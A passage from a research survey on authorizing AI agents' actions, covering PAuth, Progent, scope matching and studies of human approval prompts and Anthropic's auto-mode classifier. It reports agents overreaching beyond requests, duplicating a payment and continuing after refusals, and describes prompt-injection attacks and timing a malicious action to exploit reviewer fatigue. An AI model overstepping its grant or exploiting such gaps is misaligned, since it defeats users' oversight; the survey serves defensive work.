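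A program could cap each supplier's share of spending, at 40% for example, but that share is a poor measure of dependence. A company that buys all its paper from one shop can switch quickly. A shortage of a component that accounts for 2% of spending may halt production if only one firm makes it. Two suppliers may also rely on the same factory, so splitting orders between them gives little protection.

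*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes a broader kind of counter. It keeps a running total across agents, workflows and customers, and refuses any otherwise allowed action that would push the total over the budget. This requires assigning each action an amount to add to the total. An order for parts has no fixed amount by which it increases dependence on a supplier, because its effect varies with earlier orders and with what the other suppliers do.

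Disclosures can accumulate in a similar way. An agent might tell a supplier that a factory will close for repairs, then ask a week later for faster delivery to another site. Each message may be harmless alone, but together they could reveal where the company is short of stock. A program can count the messages, and some systems that Zhou and Zhang survey keep a history of what an agent has disclosed. But to limit what the agent discloses over time, someone would have to know what the supplier could infer from that history.

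Zhang, Xiang and colleagues observe that users typically grant a standing permission in advance, and that nobody re-evaluates its purpose or cumulative effect as payments continue. They want future systems to consider how much an agent has spent, how often it deals with others and with whom, and to tighten its permissions when its behaviour changes. Such a system might flag that one supplier was getting every order, but the company would still have to find out whether anyone else could make the parts.

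## Deriving the permitted actions from a task description

When Sharma and colleagues object that a $500 cap would let an agent pay $499 instead of the $100 its user asked for, they are separating a standing limit, which an administrator writes in advance for every task, from the authority that comes with one particular task. The two can work together, in which case a payment has to satisfy

amount ≤ 500 and amount = 100.

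Few people would write the second condition by hand for every errand. Because the user has already described the errand, several research groups have tried to derive the grant automatically from that description.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give an example of what such a grant should contain. A developer using GitLab, a service for managing code, tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. Within the developer's account, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Christodorescu and colleagues consider such grants hard to infer in general, because people often leave tasks underspecified.

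### How PAuth derives the expected call

In Sharma and colleagues' PAuth, each service works out for itself which calls the task requires instead of trusting the agent, which an attacker may control. For example, if the task is "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account" and the balance is $400, the task requires a $100 payment from the Chase account.

1. The user signs the text of the task, so that the agent cannot alter it, and both banks receive it.
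2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program. The model receives the task and the list of tools but has no access to the web or other outside data, where an attacker might plant instructions.
3. Ordinary code at Chase extracts from this program the call that Chase should expect, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. Here it is a transfer from the user's Chase account to Citi, and the amount is Citi.getBalance(user) / 4.
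4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns the number 400 in an envelope, a signed record that also states which call produced the number.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100 and attaches the envelope. Chase's software verifies Citi's signature, calculates 400 / 4 = 100, compares the amount and both accounts with the request, and makes the transfer.

If the agent requested $101, or $100 for another recipient, Chase would ask the user whether she wanted that transfer. PAuth never refuses a call outright, so a "blocked" call in its results is one that triggers a question to the user.

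Chase needs the envelope because it can't look up a balance at Citi. Without the envelope, a compromised agent could claim that the balance was $4,000 and ask for $1,000.

A slice can also include conditions. If the user had asked for the payment only when the balance was over $1,000, no payment would match the slice at a balance of $400. In one test task, a user wants the cheapest item in a shop, provided it costs less than $80. The bank's slice requires a signed product list, a price under $80 for the cheapest item, confirmation that the shop added the item to the cart, and a payment equal to the cart's total. The user never stated the product or the amount, but a program can check her rule for choosing the product.

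### The AuthBench results

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthBench, from 95 tasks in AgentDojo's four simulated environments and five shopping tasks of their own. They added 634 off-task calls. Some change an amount or a recipient, some use a tool that the task doesn't need, and some skip a condition. They ran every task in its original wording, and also ran a fully specified version of each task whose original wording left something out.

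| Wording of the tasks | Tasks that ran without a question to the user | Off-task calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The results were the same in AgentDojo and in OpenClaw, where the services ran separately and exchanged envelopes over a network. GPT-4.1 did the translation, and three other models also correctly translated the tasks they received. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model and the type of task, and each server involved bears the cost of its own translation. Without translation, the user would have had to approve every tool call to get the same assurance, and 44 of the tasks took at least three calls, including 26 that took at least five.

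PAuth blocks every call that doesn't match an expected one, and the researchers built the off-task calls so that they wouldn't match. The perfect blocking score therefore mainly confirms that the translations were accurate and the checking code worked.

A correct payment that the agent makes twice is harder to catch. It fits none of the three kinds of off-task call, and the matching procedure checks values and conditions but doesn't count how often a call has run. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a small test of task-specific rules written by researchers, mentions a pilot run in which an agent duplicated a legitimate payment. Rules about tools and resources didn't prevent this because they don't limit how many times an action may happen. Sharma and colleagues also leave it to each service to stop an agent from reusing an authorized call in a different session. A bank using PAuth would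 still need the reservations and duplicate detection described in the previous section.

### What the other 29 tasks lacked

All 29 incomplete tasks were among AgentDojo's 95, about 31% of that set. The five shopping tasks were complete from the start. Sharma and colleagues print one rewritten example from each of the four environments.

| Original request | What the researchers added |
|---|---|
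| Check and update next month's rent payment | The subject of the scheduled payment, "Rent", and the new amount, 1200.00 |
| Invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", using details in a message from Bob | Her name and email address, and the channels "general" and "random" |
| Work out how much time there is to get to lunch with Sarah | That the time starts at the end of the meeting before lunch |
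| Add a calendar reminder on 15 October to book a table | The reminder's start and end times, 18:00 and 19:00 |

These short additions come from different sources. An agent could find the colleague's address by reading Bob's message. The user may not care about the time of the reminder. Somebody has to decide which channels are necessary, unless Bob's message makes that clear. Only the user or her landlord can say what the new rent is.

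If a call depends on a file, or on text a language model has not yet produced, the slice contains a placeholder that no value can match, so the call always leads to a question. The agent can avoid the question by first reading Bob's message, then adding the address to the task, highlighting it, and asking the user to sign the new version.

This gives an attacker another opportunity. If he has tampered with the message, the agent may put his address into the task, and once the user signs it, every server will treat the address as part of her request. Sharma and colleagues' security claim assumes that the user carefully reviews every task before submitting it. They believe current models can fill most of these gaps, but AuthBench doesn't test whether an agent fills them correctly or whether users notice a bad addition, because they supplied the complete versions of the tasks.

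#### Is ambiguity a separate problem?

Sharma and colleagues expect the objection that natural language is too ambiguous to authorize anything precisely. They reply that ambiguity and excessive permission are separate problems. Even a perfectly clear request gets an overly broad OAuth scope, and clarifying a vague one wouldn't narrow the scope. To handle ambiguity, they would have the agent restate the task for the user to confirm, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary before booking.

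This is a convincing criticism of OAuth, but it is less convincing about how much of an open-ended task PAuth can govern, because PAuth spares the user questions only once the ambiguity is gone. Almost a third of AgentDojo's tasks needed additions, even though the tasks are mostly short errands whose outcome a program can score.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives "triage these tickets" as an example of a request that states a goal but not the permitted operations, objects or recipients. A server could translate part of the request into permitted actions, such as reading each open ticket and setting its priority, but the priority values would be placeholders. To fill them in, the agent would have to do the triage first and ask the user to sign the result, with ticket 12 urgent, ticket 13 low and so on. Her signature would prevent any later change to the priorities,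 but she would be authorizing the agent's judgement, which was not in her request. The same problem arises when the agent has to write something, such as a summary of a report to send to a colleague, because the exact text doesn't exist until the agent has written it.

A user can make some open requests exact by supplying a rule for choosing. "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting" doesn't determine a flight. "Book the cheapest domestic flight in the same cabin that lands before the meeting" comes much closer, and a server could handle it like a request for the cheapest item under $80. The user has to know that she wants this rule, and to accept a 5 a.m. flight if it is the cheapest.

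### When the translation is wrong

PAuth depends on each server's model producing a correct program. If the program breaks the rules of the restricted language, the server prompts the model again, at most twice, and authorizes nothing if those attempts also fail. A valid program can still misrepresent the task. Sharma and colleagues argue that such an error will nearly always lead to an unnecessary question, since a harmful call would pass only if the wrong rule happened to contain the attacker's account number and amount.

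One of their two worked examples appears to contain an error of this harmless kind. A user has moved house, gives the account number of her new landlord, and asks the agent to update her standing orders. The printed slice allows the change only if a scheduled payment to the new landlord's account already exists. Her existing rent order would normally still pay the old landlord, so the correct change would lead to a question. Two members of the team inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and judged them faithful, which suggests such errors are easy to miss.

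The argument is weaker when the agent and the server make the same mistake. In the same example, the user also asks the agent to "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The slice takes the bank's ten most recent transactions, finds the first incoming payment of exactly 10.00, and allows a refund to its sender. The request doesn't name the friend, and nothing in the slice establishes who is one, so if a shop had also paid her 10.00 that week, the first match might be the shop. An honest agent that read the request the same way would send the money there without a question.

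PAuth has other drawbacks. Every service involved receives the text of the task, which could reveal the customer's bank to a shop or her travel plans to a bank. Every service also needs a language model, or a trusted intermediary that runs one for it. The servers must report their own data truthfully. If the Citi balance changes between the lookup and the payment, it is unclear which amount the user meant.

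### Rules that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also starts with rules derived from a request, but it lets a language model revise them as the agent learns more. It checks every call against rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Forbidding rules take precedence, and a call that matches no rule doesn't run.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The agent doesn't yet know what those tasks are.

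| What the agent has learned | Change to the rules | How Progent treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | Allow a search for that email | First set of rules |
| Alice wants a summary of recent emails, posted on Slack | Also allow reading mail, looking up Slack details and posting on Slack | Expansion, which needs approval |
| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Allow posts only to "alice" | Narrowing, which takes effect automatically |
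| One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox | None, or a proposal to allow outgoing mail if the attacker has fooled the model | The proposal is an expansion, which the approver can refuse |

A program called an SMT solver, which determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, decides whether a change is a narrowing. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current rules P allow, and let P′ be the proposed rules. The change takes effect automatically only if

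A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A change that removes nine permissions and adds one counts as an expansion. A model that has read an attacker's text can propose any change, but it can't expand the grant by itself.

This guarantee is relative to the rules already in force. If the model's first draft allows payments to anyone, keeping that permission is not an expansion, so the solver never flags it. An attacker can't influence the first draft, because the model writes it from the user's request and the list of tools, but the draft may still permit too much.

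An automatic narrowing can also restrict the rules to the wrong value. In the example, the rules allow posts to any Slack user until the agent has looked up the name. If an attacker could make the lookup return his own name, limiting posts to him would count as a narrowing and take effect without approval. The rules already allowed posts to him, so the grant would be no wider, but it would now exclude the right recipient.

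#### Results with and without revisions

Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection in AgentDojo, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the rules.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First set of rules, with no revisions | 2.5% |
| Revisions, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

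The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Most of the protection came from the first set of rules, so the user's own words are often enough to exclude what an attacker wants. The third row is meant as a worst case, in which the user approves everything. For the last row, the researchers assumed a very good reviewer who would never allow payments without restricting the recipient and would reject any malicious address.

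On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the attacker's tool had a name and description much like those of a legitimate tool and seemed relevant to the task.

Only 6% of the revisions in AgentDojo were expansions, which suggests approvals would be rare, although the share of tasks that need at least one approval could be higher. Before any task began, the researchers had also allowed all read-only tools they considered non-sensitive, which may have reduced the need for expansions.

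The researchers left out two of AgentDojo's attacks, in which planted text persuades the agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel. Rules that let the agent choose a hotel would also let it choose the attacker's. Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't prevent attacks that use only the permissions a task needs. Open-ended tasks leave more such choices to the agent, so the low attack rates are a poor guide to how well derived rules would govern those tasks.

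#### How Progent and PAuth differ

Progent prompts the user less often than PAuth about content that the agent writes. In the Slack example, Progent's final rule fixes the recipient but allows any message, so the task can run without interruption. PAuth would have no exact text to compare with the message and would ask the user. However, Progent wouldn't detect anything in the summary that the user wanted to keep private.

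To allow a payment of a quarter of the Citi balance, Progent's model could read the $400 balance and restrict the payment to $100. But the model would have to do the division correctly, and the rule would depend on its reading of the balance instead of Citi's signature. A rule that is too broad lets an unwanted call run, while one that is too narrow usually causes a delay or an unfinished task, because Progent blocks the call and sends the agent an error message with the reason and an instruction to try something else.

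Zhou and Zhang distinguish filling in a detail of an existing grant from expanding the grant, a distinction that neither system fully captures. A company directory may supply Alice's address if the grant already covers the partner's contact person. An instruction in a document to copy Bob as well would add a new recipient, which only someone with authority over the grant can approve. Progent's solver can tell these cases apart if the rules already limit mail to Alice. But if the initial rules allowed mail to anyone in the company, and Bob worked there, the solver wouldn't treat adding him as an expansion.

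A follow-up request causes a similar problem. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, the developer asks for the comment on issue 745 and then asks the agent to summarize the issue. By the second request, the agent has read a page that other people can edit. Clearing its memory and deriving new rules from the new request would be safe, but the agent would lose useful context. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend policy languages in which a program can determine how a new rule changes the agent's overall authority. Progent does this for tool calls by comparing the old and new rules.

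### Matching tasks to scopes

In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) keep OAuth's scopes and try to choose the right ones for each task. A trusted intermediary records the user's request and passes it to the authorization server. When the agent asks for a tool, a language model at the server compares the request with the tool's name and description, and the server issues a token only if the tool seems to fit the request.

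For the test, GPT-4o wrote tasks that needed one, two or three tools from a collection of 12 MCP servers. The researchers then submitted requests for the right tools and for wrong ones, most of which came from the same server as the right tool. GPT-4o also did the matching.

| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved | Estimated chance that the agent gets every tool it needs |
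|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Two | 86% | 82% | 67% |
| Three | 72% | 57% | 19% |

The last column multiplies the approval rates, assuming the decisions are independent (for example, 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.19). El Helou and colleagues report a similar combined figure for tasks with three tools, a false negative rate of up to 0.78. A typical task with three tools would therefore stall because the agent lacked at least one of them.

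The matcher's published scores imply that it also approved about 13% of the wrong tools for these tasks. The researchers picked those tools at random, whereas an attacker would presumably pick ones that sounded relevant. A simpler matcher, which measured how similar a tool's description was to that of an ideal tool, approved the right tool only 55% of the time, even when the task needed just one.

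Software derived the grant more reliably when the user had come close to listing the steps. For tasks with three tools, the language model approved 86% of the needed tools on Toucan, a public collection in which most requests read like a list of actions, compared with 57% on the researchers' own, less explicit tasks. PAuth's results follow the same pattern.

Even a correct match leaves the operands open, as OAuth scopes usually do, so another rule still has to check amounts and recipients.

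### Several plans for one request

A request may also allow several plans that need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant preparing a report from approved records. It could process the records on the company's own computers, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, so a grant derived from it would look as narrow as possible. But if the first plan would produce an adequate report, that grant would allow more disclosure than the task requires.

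They suggest looking for a plan that fits the permissions the agent already has. Let g be the goal, q the required quality, Π_q(g) the plans that reach the goal at that quality, A(π) the permissions that plan π needs, and G the permissions in the current grant. The agent looks for a plan

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

If the system finds no suitable plan, it can propose a wider grant, offer a less ambitious result or ask the user to clarify. The search needs a value for q, so somebody has to decide how good a report must be. Some plans are also hard to rank, for example when one needs access to sensitive local files and another sends less sensitive data to an outside company.

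In PAuth, the agent and each server work out a plan separately, and differences between the plans can cause problems even when every plan is acceptable. The slice for the 10.00 refund requires the agent to have looked up the last ten transactions. An agent that looked up the last twenty would hold an envelope for a different call, so the bank would probably ask the user about the refund even though the recipient and amount were correct.

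## What people do when the system asks for approval

Most of the schemes described so far send some calls to a person for approval, so their protection depends partly on how that person responds. Progent's best result and PAuth's security claim both rely on a careful reviewer. In 2026, several research groups and one large vendor tested how real people respond.

### Three permission designs for the same day

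*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compares three ways of making permission decisions. In August 2026 Ting Yan recruited adults in the United States who do not work in software, and analysed the decisions of 113 of them. All supervised the scripted day described earlier, in which seven of the 18 actions were overreach. Each participant used one of three designs:

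- **Approval of each action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** A language model had judged the actions beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions, all required by the goals, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

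| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment for differences between actions and for their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants let most of the required actions run in all three designs.

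The 35 participants with standing rules faced 245 overreach actions. Their "automatic" rules let 15 run, and their "never" rules blocked 31. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. If they had approved prompts at the 40.3% rate of the group that judged every action, their rules and refusals together would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did.

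It is unclear why they approved so many. One possible reason is that anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, which left more permissive people to answer them. This can't be the whole explanation, because 31 of the 35 chose "ask" for sending and publishing, and 15 of those 31 approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. That is at least 43% of the whole group, compared with 21% of those who judged every action. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed that any request reaching them had already passed a check, but Yan did not test this.

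Users don't always dislike overreach. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and at least 84% of participants who saw that prompt approved it in every design. Many travellers would welcome such a call. Excluding it doesn't close the gap between designs, whose approval rates for the other six actions are 32%, 40% and 61%.

### Stating a preference and committing to a rule

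Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 standing rules, "never" for 16 and "automatic" for 10. Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment. Someone who chooses "ask" prefers to judge each case herself, but she hasn't decided any of them yet. The system prompts her later, and the protection depends on her answer.

Even participants who gave clear answers about a category often did not set a matching rule for it. Before the simulated day, each participant had judged two examples in every category. In 22 cases, a participant in the standing-rules group answered "automatic" to both examples or "never" to both, but only 11 of these became the corresponding rule. Participants were also asked to approve 56 overreach actions that matched an example they had earlier answered with "never", and they approved 24 of them.

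For money, messages and deletions, "ask" was a reasonable choice, because a blanket rule would sometimes have been wrong. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreach action without hindering the task, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known that the task would never need private data. A person who delegates an open-ended task also has to set the rule before she knows which cases it will cover.

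Narrower rules might have been easier to commit to. Yan's study offered only four broad categories, so a participant could not allow messages to her roommate while forbidding public posts. The standing rules it tested did not include the amounts and recipients that a typed rule can check.

The simulation also had no real money, data or consequences. Participants had little reason to refuse $12 insurance that they would not pay for, which may have raised approval rates. But they had been told to supervise the agent and had nothing else to do, which may have made them more careful than ordinary users. More than half of the standing-rules group were recruited in a later round that assigned people only to that design. In the original randomized sample, which had only 16 participants with standing rules, the gap between standing rules and approval of each action was larger, at 25.0 points.

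### Anthropic's test of people and a classifier

Anthropic published its own comparison in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced that auto mode would become the default for several Claude Code plans. In auto mode, an action classifier decides on many of the commands that would otherwise prompt the user for approval. Anthropic supports the change with several sets of data. Exactly what the company counted matters, because it sells the product and benefits if customers let it work longer without interruption.

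Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so neither figure proves that users are careless.

A separate experiment tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands. Its published totals imply the following overlap:

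| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added little to the classifier's protection, since they refused only six of the 116 commands it missed. They also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit may explain that fall but can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

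This is strong evidence about people who click through prompts while working on something else, but weaker evidence about a developer protecting her own company's database, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment.

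Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. The model identified a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what work.

Anthropic concedes in the engineering post that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. It also recommends that people still check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

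### Whether the two studies conflict

In both studies, a model flagged more of the unwanted actions than people refused. Anthropic's testers did far worse than a classifier. Yan's results seem to conflict with this, because participants blocked the most overreach when they judged every action. But the model in Yan's automated review only selected which actions to refer to a person. It flagged all seven overreach actions, and participants then approved 46.1% of them. If the software had blocked everything the model flagged, no overreach would have run, but the agent would also have failed to book the airport ride and to delete two items the task required it to delete.

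The effect of a flag largely depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, a blocked agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user, and the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The refusal rates, 59.6% in one study and 13.6% in the other, are hard to compare. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", and supervising was their only task. Anthropic's testers saw commands while trying to finish a coding task, and some sessions had more than 50 prompts.

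The questions also differed in kind. A command that destroys data is dangerous whoever the user is, but a $25 lounge pass may be a nuisance to one traveller and a pleasant surprise to another. A classifier can often recognize the dangerous command from its effects, but to judge the lounge pass it would need information about what the traveller wants. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but its published comparison covers only Claude Code. That comparison is therefore not evidence that a classifier can judge purchases or messages better than the user can.

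### Reducing the number of prompts

Software developers describe the same decline in attention that Anthropic measured. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In self-reports like these, people may well overestimate how careful they are.

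Some users respond by switching the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that 80 of 290 reports of agents damaging files involved users who had turned on automatic approval, nicknamed "YOLO mode", often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic's data from June 2026 suggest that broad permissions are common. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands, and many of these rules covered any Python program, which can do almost anything a shell can.

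*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that users of the products it examined often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they could neither inspect nor control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance.

A simple model shows how asking more often could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assumes that a reviewer judges the first C requests perfectly and then tires. After ℓ requests, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

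r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. The catch rate then falls by 2 percentage points per request, reaching 60% at the 45th. An attacker can exploit this by placing one malicious action after 50 harmless ones. If the system refers 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, the malicious one arrives as about the 45th request and has a 40% chance of getting through. If the system refers only 26% of them, it arrives as about the 14th and the reviewer catches it.

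Turan also ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions. With C = 25, 57% of the dangerous actions ran when every action was referred to a reviewer, compared with 42% when 64% of all actions were referred. This pattern follows from the model's assumption that reviewers tire, so it isn't independent evidence about people. Results from Anthropic's testers support the direction of the curve but not its starting point, since even fresh testers caught only about one dangerous command in six.

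It is better to remove the prompts that leave a person nothing to judge than simply to reduce their number. Yan's standing rules cut prompts from 18 to 10.9 but also blocked less overreach. If a program can establish that a $20 refund goes to the original payer, asking a clerk to approve it uses up attention she may need later for an unusual request.

An organization can also check whether its reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many they catch, much as Anthropic did with its altered prompts. If reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time, that is weaker evidence of inattention, because the agent may have improved.

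### What the prompt shows

People who read an approval prompt still need enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompt designs on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer saw one design and judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
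|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

When the prompt showed exact details, such as the recipient and the file, people approved fewer unsafe actions and only slightly fewer legitimate ones. Typed actions have an advantage here because software can take the recipient and amount for the prompt directly from the fields it is about to check, so the agent can't describe one payment and request another. Hossain and colleagues also tie the approval to those exact values, so any later change requires another check.

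An approval prompt can show much less about what an untyped command will do than about a typed action. In 31 of the 290 reports of file damage, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it lets any code in the script run.

Details of a single action can also fail to reveal a problem that built up over several steps. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the reviewer can't recognize the violation from the call alone. The fullest prompt quotes the user's restriction and shows that the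 attachment came from the raw rows.

The benefit of this combined statement over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design. A mistaken statement could also mislead a reviewer who trusts it. Because half the requests were malicious, the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one bad request in a thousand.

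Yan's prompts showed the data, recipient or amount in plain language, and participants still approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions. A traveller can see what a lounge pass costs, but she has to remember that she never asked for one. Quoting her original request beside the proposed action might help. Hossain and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but they added the restriction and the log together, so they cannot separate the effects of the two.

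Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also state whether an action is reversible and how to undo it. Their interviewees considered this when they judged deletions, but nobody in the study tested such a prompt. Yan suggests running reversible actions automatically after a short countdown, during which the user can cancel.

### Reusing an approval within its bounds

Many products offer a choice between approving a call once and always allowing the tool. With the second option, a user who approves one email also approves every later email to anyone, with any attachment. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces Conleash, a system that offers narrower choices, such as always allowing emails to one recipient with attachments from one folder.

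Conleash describes each call by four properties: where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what effects the call has. If φ is the description of a new call and φ′ that of a call the user has approved for reuse, the new call runs without a prompt when

φ ⊑ φ′,

which means that it is no broader in any of the four respects. Suppose an agent asks to search a folder of sales documents and the user allows all searches there. A later search in the same folder goes ahead. A search of her whole home directory leads to a new prompt, and so does an attempt to delete something in the sales folder.

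In Li and colleagues' study of 16 people, participants chose a scoped "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash. With ordinary prompts, they chose "always allow" for the whole tool in 13.3% of decisions. Conleash let 41.9% of calls run under an earlier approval, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. They were much more willing to decide future cases in advance than Yan's participants, who mostly chose "ask". The two studies had different users, who also faced different decisions. Li and colleagues asked about a narrow range of actions while a concrete example was on the screen, whereas Yan asked about all spending or all deletion before anything had happened.

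Narrow approvals still lead to prompts when work moves into new areas. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions by software developers and found that 291 of the 1,435 calls went beyond what the user had authorized. Conleash caught 278 of them, an average of between five and six per session. A call can go beyond an earlier approval without being harmful, so many of these prompts may concern actions the developer would have wanted. Conleash also uses a language model to describe the calls, and inconsistent descriptions caused some unnecessary prompts in tests.

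An approval can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang note that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval may invalidate a message that hasn't been sent yet. Conleash's rules can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", although *Mandato* and OpenFGA both support expiry dates.

Yan suggests that software could propose a rule after several similar approvals, for example to allow messages to one recipient but keep asking about new ones. The user should have to confirm the proposal. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline, and software that learned from them automatically would turn careless approvals into lasting permissions.

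### Approving a plan and refusing an approach

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't show that they catch dangerous steps. A developer may reject a plan just because she would organize the code differently.

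Asking for approval at the planning stage still makes sense. A plan for the $3,000 holiday discussed earlier could show the family the dates, the refund terms and the hotel's distance from the beach before the agent books anything. The family could then correct all of them in one answer. If software turned the approved plan into typed rules, the agent would need to ask again only before departing from them.

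In an open-ended task, the later steps may depend on what the agent finds, so one approval at the start cannot cover everything. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. Intermediate confirmation would suit a research task in which the agent finds three possible suppliers and only then needs to know which one to contact.

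Refusals need a clear scope. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while it was debugging a program. Codex eventually stopped asking and kept working, and he couldn't tell whether its new method respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to distinguish between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out any approach that requires the password. A program can enforce the narrower refusal by blocking one call, but to enforce the broader one it has to recognize every other tool or command that would obtain or use the password.

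## Where tasks have no fixed list of actions

Open-ended tasks often require an agent to have the freedom to run any command, which makes it hard to keep the agent away from a password. The agent may also learn which resources it needs only by doing the work. Its output may be free text or code, which fits a typed field whatever it contains.

### Shells, browsers and generated code

A shell is a program that runs text commands, such as one to delete a file or start another program. When an agent has a shell tool, each call has one operator, "run a command", and one operand, the text of the command. This is a valid action schema, but it covers both listing a folder and wiping a disk.

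An effect contract doesn't solve the problem. An accurate contract for a shell tool would have to list everything the agent's account can do on the machine, because there is a command for each of those things. A program that compares this contract with the grant will refuse every command, including harmless ones, unless the grant permits everything on the list, in which case it will allow every command. To do better, the program has to work out the effects of each command separately.

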